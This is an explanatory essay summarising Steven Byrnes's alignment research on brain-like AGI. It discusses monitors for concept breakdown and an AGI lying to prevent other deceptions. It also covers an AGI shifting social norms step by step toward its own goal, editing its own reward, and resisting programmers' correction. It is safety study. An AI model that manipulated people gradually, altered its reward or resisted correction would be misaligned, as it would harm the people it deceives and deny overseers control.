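Byrnes is cautiously optimistic that a simple monitoring program could at least notice when the AGI's concepts were breaking down. An assessor might become very uncertain, or two assessors that usually agree might give opposite answers. The TD error might flip between positive and negative as the AGI considered different aspects of the same plan. The world-model might settle into a state it had previously rated very improbable. Deciding what the AGI should do next is harder, and Byrnes has three suggestions.

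The AGI could refuse to act in unclear cases. Whenever the monitor detected one, it would force the value of the thought below zero, and the AGI would drop the plan. Byrnes thinks an early AGI that sometimes froze could still do important work, such as designing a safer successor, as long as it wasn't put in charge of something where freezing would be dangerous, such as a burning aeroplane. If it froze too often, it would have the same drawback as strict thresholds.

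The monitor could also refer unclear cases to the programmers. It would stop the AGI and print out its neural activity, and the programmers would work out what the AGI had been thinking about and assign a value by hand. This would keep humans as the source of truth, but it needs far better interpretability tools than Byrnes expects to have. An AGI's thought might not correspond to anything a person could look at, whereas someone checking an image classifier can look at the picture it had trouble classifying.

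Or the AGI could want to ask its supervisor, as a helpful person does when instructions are unclear. It could then use its full intelligence to spot doubtful cases and explain them. But "check with my supervisor" is also a learned concept with unclear cases. The supervisor might be drunk or dead, or the AGI might ask a leading question. The safeguard is meant to protect against mistakes in the AGI's motivation, but it relies on that same motivation.

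Paul Christiano has argued that a helpful AGI would want to correct flaws in its own helpfulness, so small mistakes would tend to shrink. Byrnes is uncertain but leans against this. If the AGI's idea of what people want had drifted, it might look at its own preferences and see nothing to correct.

By July 2026, in *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, he had come to think programmers should mostly let the updates continue, as they do in people. He hopes to postpone some of the hardest cases by building an AGI that advises people instead of acting alone, since many new situations would then arise only after it had started helping with the problem. But he warns that hard thinking about philosophy can disrupt an AGI's concepts even without new technology. His preference for continued updates favours supporting a value with a reward over locking it, provided somebody can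 keep the reward aimed at the right thing.

### "People deceive" and "I deceive"

A reward for flourishing does not limit how the AGI brings it about, so the programmers would also want the AGI to object to deceiving people. But labelled videos show only other people's deception, so they run into the first-person problem.

Suppose an assessor trained on such videos subtracts 5 for every deception the AGI expects to happen. The AGI finds it can prevent ten frauds by telling one lie. Doing nothing scores −50 and lying scores −5, so it lies. An AGI that objected specifically to its own lying would look for another way to stop the frauds.

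In *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Byrnes argues that an AGI would not pick up good behaviour just by watching well-behaved people, because watching teaches facts but does not change desires. He imagines someone without social drives who sees a man queue and get an ice cream. The observer learns that queueing leads to ice cream, but will join the queue only if they already want one. Even people with social drives do not copy everyone. They become less likely to try skateboarding if someone they despise takes it up.

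Language models avoid much of this problem because pretraining teaches them to produce what they observe. If the next letter in a text is "a", training makes the model more likely to produce "a" in the same context. A brain-like AGI would learn to predict how other people look and sound, but those predictions would not become commands for its own body. The fact that language models learn manners from human text is therefore weak evidence that such an AGI would learn them from videos.

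The programmers might use interpretability tools to find how the AGI represents itself, then connect that representation to its concept of deception. Byrnes mentions this only as a possibility, and has put more work into understanding how human instincts solve the problem. Someone who notices that all their friends wear green lipstick may start wanting to wear it too, so people evidently have some way to turn a fact about others into a desire about themselves.

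*Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* explains this with two innate rewards. Sympathy Reward makes it pleasant to think that a friend is happy. Approval Reward makes it pleasant when a friend or idol thinks well of you, and it grows into pride. Videos could train an AGI's sympathy but not its desire for approval, because nobody in a video is reacting to the AGI. For that, it would have to talk to real people, who might say "great!" when it solved a problem for them.

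An AGI rewarded with approval would probably learn to make a good impression rather than to be honest, because every approved action would have pleased somebody even though not all of them would be honest. Byrnes prefers a less direct way to teach honesty. Someone who loves drinking wine tends to admire people who know about wine, and then becomes proud of knowing about it too. Similarly, an AGI that hated confusion and enjoyed understanding things might come to admire people who explain things clearly, and take pride in being honest and clear itself.

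Byrnes thinks his own scruples about honesty developed this way. He admits the plan is so convoluted that he would never have thought of it without the human example, and he is still unsure how some of the steps work. The plan would also give the programmers a reason to keep a drive similar to curiosity, which they might otherwise phase out to protect flourishing.

### Caring about results and caring about conduct

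Byrnes argues that an AGI needs both desires about how to act, such as pride in being honest, and desires largely about how the world turns out, such as a desire for human flourishing. If an AGI cared only about making people feel good, it might strap everyone to tables and put them on heroin drips. But an AGI with no desires about the future would be too ineffective to count as an AGI.

His worry is that the desire for a result will eventually win. Safety researchers call a similar difficulty the "nearest unblocked strategy" problem. If programmers forbid one way of reaching a goal, the AI looks for the most similar way they have not forbidden. The essay *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that desires about conduct can make an AI safe without closely resembling human desires, but acknowledges that this argument does not remove the concern.

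Byrnes imagines an AGI that wants to fill the universe with pleasure and also wants to follow society's norms. It might gradually shift the norms until they allowed the first goal, without ever openly breaking them. The invented scores below show how this could happen if the AGI judges its conduct one step at a time.

| Plan | Result | Conduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Force the change on everyone at once | 10 | −20 | −10 |
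| Shift people's norms in 100 small steps | 10 | 100 × −0.05 = −5 | 5 |
| Help people openly within today's norms | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The AGI chooses the second plan because no single step seems very bad. The conduct scores could even improve along the way, because each change in the norms would make the next step more acceptable.

A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* gave a reason why desires about conduct may be the weaker kind. Someone whose quickest route to work goes through a terrible-smelling passage dislikes the smell, but doesn't object to wearing a mask that stops them noticing it. A dislike felt only in the moment gives a person no reason to preserve it, whereas a long-term goal does, because any plan to abandon the goal scores badly by the goal's own standard.

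Byrnes presents the worry as an argument between an optimist and a pessimist. The optimist replies that desires about conduct need not be short-sighted. An AGI that took pride in treating people fairly could consider all 100 steps together and recognise them as manipulation. The plan's conduct score would then be −20 instead of −5, so the AGI would reject it and choose to help people openly.

An older proposal by Byrnes uses the same idea. In it, the AGI scores each plan on its final result and on whether "the humans will remain in control". The second test applies throughout the plan, so a plan to seize control now and hand it back later would fail.

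The optimist also argues that some workable balance must exist. An extremely strong desire for other people's happiness would overwhelm everything else, and an extremely weak one would have no effect, so some settings in between should be useful. The scores in the table support this, but they also suggest that the useful range could shrink. Suppose conduct is still judged step by step and the programmers multiply every result by a weight. Open help then beats the gradual plan as long as the weight is below about 0.71. If the AGI becomes so capable that the gradual plan would produce a result of 100, the weight has to be below about 0.05. A balance that worked in testing might therefore fail in a more capable AGI.

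Byrnes concludes that the pessimist was wrong to call the problem unsolvable in principle, but that the problem could still occur in practice. He does not know the right balance. Human behavior is somewhat encouraging, since people don't normally force one another into machines that produce endless pleasure. The pessimist suspects that human culture is slowly heading that way. The optimist answers that culture drifts without anybody in charge, whereas a single powerful AGI could plan ahead.

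Desires about conduct might also depend on a risk of being found out, which a very powerful AGI would not face. When Byrnes feels tempted to lie, he imagines somebody finding out and feels ashamed, so he wondered whether this was all that kept him honest. He decided that pride in being honest matters more to him than fear of discovery, because he also dislikes lying when the other person would hardly mind, and he readily annoys people by disagreeing with them when he is sure he is right. He tentatively thinks such pride can survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if the AGI acquires it in the right way.

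### When the AGI protects its own values

Besides avoiding experiences that would change its values, an AGI could alter its own reward. Byrnes points out in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that some people already do something similar. An alcoholic may take disulfiram, which makes drinking unpleasant, and someone addicted to opioids may take naltrexone, which blocks their effects. The person's reward function gives the addictive substance a high reward, but their value function rates using it as bad, so they change the reward to match the value.

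Suppose a person gives drinking a value of −4, each drink brings a reward of 6, and the learning rate is 0.1. If nothing else follows, the value of drinking will rise above zero after five drinks. If the person takes disulfiram and it changes the reward to −4, the new reward is value-preserving because the TD error is zero.

This helps only if the AGI's values are right, as with an AGI that edits its own learning rate. An AGI that cared about human flourishing could protect the hand-set value by removing a reward for flattery. But an AGI whose assessor responded to talk about flourishing, rather than to flourishing itself, might refuse to watch the labelled videos that could correct the mistake.

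A reward that supports the hand-set value should make the AGI less inclined to interfere with ordinary learning, which no longer threatens what it cares about. The AGI would still have a reason to resist programmers who wanted to change the reward.

Byrnes does not think resistance is inevitable, since an AGI may have other desires too. People often accept that their desires will change over the decades, and many think they have become wiser. A reader of *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* doubted that this applies to AGIs far more intelligent than people, because ordinary people don't pursue their goals hard enough to think of protecting them. The reader added that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a safety organisation, had looked for a stable motivation that would lead an agent to accept correction but had not found one. Rubi Hudson's later method makes an agent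 accept correction, but only if the agent maximises its reward.

The best protection may be to get the timing right. In a discussion of the 2023 plan, Byrnes said he would like an AGI either to be happy about the process that edits its desires or to be unable to stop it. He wanted that process to do most of its work before the AGI could do anything large and irreversible. If an AGI released plagues, learning to regret it later would not undo the harm. He would let the AGI edit the process only once he trusted its desires more than he trusted the process.

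Programmers who set a value by hand would therefore have to find mistakes in the concept while the AGI was still too weak to resist correction. Byrnes warned in 2025 that an agent's ability to edit its own reward makes it hard to predict what the agent will end up trying to do. But in 2026 he wrote that if programmers let an AGI's values keep changing, they can trust it to use foresight to preserve the values that are important to it.
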